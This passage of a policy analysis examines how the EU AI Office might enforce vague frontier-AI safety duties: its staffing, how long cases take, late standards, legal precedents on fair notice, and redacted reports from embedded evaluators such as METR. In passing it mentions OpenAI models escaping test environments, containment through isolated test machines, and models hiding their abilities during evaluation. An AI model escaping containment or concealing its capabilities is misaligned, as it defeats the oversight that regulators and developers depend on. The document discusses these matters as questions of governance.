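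Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and asking questions first is sensible. But the first case may do little to clarify what counts as a sufficient safeguard, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Losing that argument would leave the Commission with "appropriate" as undefined as before, while winning it would establish that the duty covers internal tests, though perhaps not how well developers must isolate them.

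### Thirty-six people

Just before the AI Office's new enforcement powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate from September of about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. The chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

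A recent outside assessment gives a rough idea of how much 36 people can do. The evaluator METR spent from 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks of work to study one question at one company.

If each official works 44 weeks a year, 36 officials have about 1,580 person-weeks, enough for 57 studies of that size. The Code has four compulsory risks, so studying each one once at 15 companies would take 60 studies. Repeating them every six months, to match the Code's reporting interval for the most capable models, would take 120 a year. A unit of 100 people could do about 157 a year. The chairs' figure therefore looks reasonable for the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind, but not generous if the law covers many more.

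This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because the AI Office doesn't need to study every risk at every company so closely. It can concentrate on the few strongest models and read the other reports quickly. But the estimate assumes that all 36 people only evaluate models, that they are as experienced as METR's staff, and that every company cooperates. The office can appoint outside experts, and Mätzler reports that it has recruited a lead scientific adviser. He also reports that it has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and these may be the way to decide where to look that takes the least effort.

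A shortage of staff hampers enforcement of open-textured duties more than enforcement of deadlines. One official can check in an afternoon whether a company met a deadline, but deciding whether its safeguards are "sufficiently robust" could take a team months. If the team doesn't have the time, the developer's own assessment stands, much as Northern Rock's did.

### Thirteen months per case

The Commission has not finished a case under the AI Act, but its first cases under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggest how long one might take. On 25 March 2024 it opened investigations into Apple and Meta, among others. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500m for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200m over the choice it gave users between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The cases took 13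 months, compared with the law's target of 12.

An AI case could easily take longer. The Digital Markets Act spells out what platforms must allow, and officials could read Apple's terms for themselves. A dispute over whether a developer tested its model well enough would depend on experts, private data and a model the developer might have changed since. The AI Act also sets no target date for a decision. But the Commission can test a model directly, and a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe may settle early.

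OpenAI had at least four leading models in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex by February, GPT-5.6 by July, GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December. If the Commission had had its powers in February and opened a 13-month case about GPT-5.3-Codex then, it would have reached a decision in March 2027, at least three models later. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow more than ninefold in those 13 months.

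If proceedings over the summer's incidents opened in January 2027 and took 13 months, they would end in February 2028, about 19 months after OpenAI's models escaped. An appeal could add years. Google challenged a 2017 fine over its shopping service until it lost in September 2024.

A late ruling is more useful if it also applies to newer models. If the Commission ruled in 2028 that developers must cut test machines off from the internet, that would still be useful, because isolation will matter for stronger models too. But a ruling that a particular filter was good enough for GPT-5.3-Codex would be nearly useless by then. The Commission could reduce this problem by explaining its rulings in terms of the attacker a safeguard must stop, as the Code does for testing, and not only in terms of the model under review.

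Developers may also change their behaviour long before a decision. A company that receives detailed questions about its test environments has good reason to improve them before it replies. The threat of a fine can therefore make developers more careful within weeks, but it works best on those that expect the Commission to impose one. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to be ready to go beyond asking questions and to evaluate models, issue fines and remove models from the market.

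### The standards that came late

Lawmakers can avoid some of these cases by having experts fill in the detail beforehand, but that is slow too. The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. These duties are also worded generally, requiring, for example, an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies were supposed to learn what the words meant from technical standards, and a company that followed an officially recognised standard would be presumed to comply.

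In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. With the standards still unfinished, the EU postponed most of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement also reflected governments' worries about Europe's competitiveness, but the late standards gave companies a strong argument that they could not fairly be expected to comply yet.

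This postponement did not cover the duties for frontier models, partly because the Code had already supplied some detail. Its chairs went from a first draft to a final text in eight months and finished about ten weeks late. They were quicker than CEN and CENELEC because a small group of experts wrote the text, while those bodies have to seek agreement among national bodies and industry. The drawback of the faster process is that following the Code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption that following an official standard would.

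The delay is a problem for anyone who hopes technical standards will make "appropriate" precise for frontier AI. A standard that took three years to write would describe methods from several model generations earlier. If regulators waited for it, they would also leave the duty unenforced until it was finished.

### Could the developer have known?

Companies can fairly object to fines for breaching a duty when nobody could have told them in advance what it required. For example, a developer that tested a model for two weeks before releasing it may learn only from the Commission's decision that it needed to test for four weeks.

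American courts dealt with part of this problem in *LabMD v FTC* (2018). LabMD was a small laboratory in Atlanta that tested samples for cancer. An employee installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013 and ordered it in 2016 to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme.

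A federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. It imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had failed to adopt a particular safeguard. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needed the safeguard, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help the judge decide between them. A judge can punish a company only for disobeying a clear command, so nobody could enforce the order.

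The court in this case objected to an order that merely repeated a general duty of reasonable security. It did not hold that the duty itself was invalid, and it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unlawful. Critics of open-textured duties sometimes read too much into the case. The FTC responded to the ruling by writing more specific orders that required steps such as training staff every year and encrypting data. So a law can stay general, but the regulator has to turn it into something like a rule by the time it orders a particular company to act.

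The same logic would apply to an order under Article 93, although American judgments do not bind EU courts. If the Commission told OpenAI to take "appropriate measures" to contain its models, both sides could argue indefinitely about whether OpenAI had obeyed. An order to disconnect test machines from the internet and have outsiders try to break out every three months would be much easier to check. The Commission's procedural regulation already requires it to specify the technical means, the components and the deadline when it demands access to a model.

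This kind of enforcement can also be slow. In the LabMD case, five years passed between the complaint and the judgment, and the company had largely shut down by early 2014.

Defenders of general duties reply that a company can get notice from sources other than the statute. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that it had no fair warning of what data security the law required. Hackers had broken into its systems three times. The FTC had already published a guide to data security and brought complaints against companies with similar weaknesses. The court thought Wyndham should have realized, after the second break-in at the latest, that its conduct might be unlawful.

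AI developers have several sources of guidance on what counts as sufficient. The Code describes what its drafters expected, the Commission can publish guidelines, and developers can infer from the Commission's questions what it considers important. Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Lawmakers could also create safe harbours, which are specific steps a developer can take to be protected from a fine. A safe harbour would have to expire quickly, or it would protect developers that kept using outdated safeguards.

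One drawback of dialogue is that only the company involved learns what the Commission expects, unless the Commission publishes what it agreed. Dialogue also lets the developer propose the measures, and a small regulatory unit may find it hard to ask for better ones.

The EU can also keep the first penalty small. In 2003 the Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped chemical companies run a cartel, €1,000, because it had not clearly punished a consultancy for this before. In 2009 it fined the same firm €348,000 for similar conduct, and the EU's courts upheld both decisions. A nominal first fine for an inadequate AI safeguard would warn the whole industry without punishing one company heavily for misjudging what the law required. But it would not deter a first breach, which could itself cause a catastrophe.

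These replies work well for familiar failures, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, but less well where experts disagree, for instance about how much testing is enough to rule out that a model is hiding its abilities. The Commission will therefore probably begin with breaches that are easy to prove, such as late reports, misleading answers or a developer ignoring its own framework. That would be fair to developers, but the hardest parts of "appropriate" would stay undefined the longest.

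### Where the facts come from

Most of the facts an official needs to judge a safeguard are held by the company. According to Uuk, the open letter's signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Under the procedural regulation, the AI Office can now demand model weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

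Developers have begun to give access to outside evaluators they choose themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

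Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's first report under this arrangement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

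A second report shows how much the hidden material can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

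Someone who read only the public version would have had good reason to think the threshold was still some way off. The redactions may be justified, since publishing the details could speed up a race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But competitors can't learn what evidence was enough, and the public can't check whether METR was too lenient. A regulator that could demand the private version would be in a much better position, although the Commission must also protect business secrets and may have to redact the decisions that other developers need as precedents.

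Embedded evaluators can't replace the regulator, because they can't order a company to do anything and the company can decline to renew their access. If the AI Office appointed them as its experts, they could still do much of the work that 36 officials can't. But when the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but its access agreement may well count as a contract. Applying the rule strictly would exclude the evaluators who know the companies best. If the Commission were lenient, a developer could influence who judges it, because it chooses which evaluators get access.
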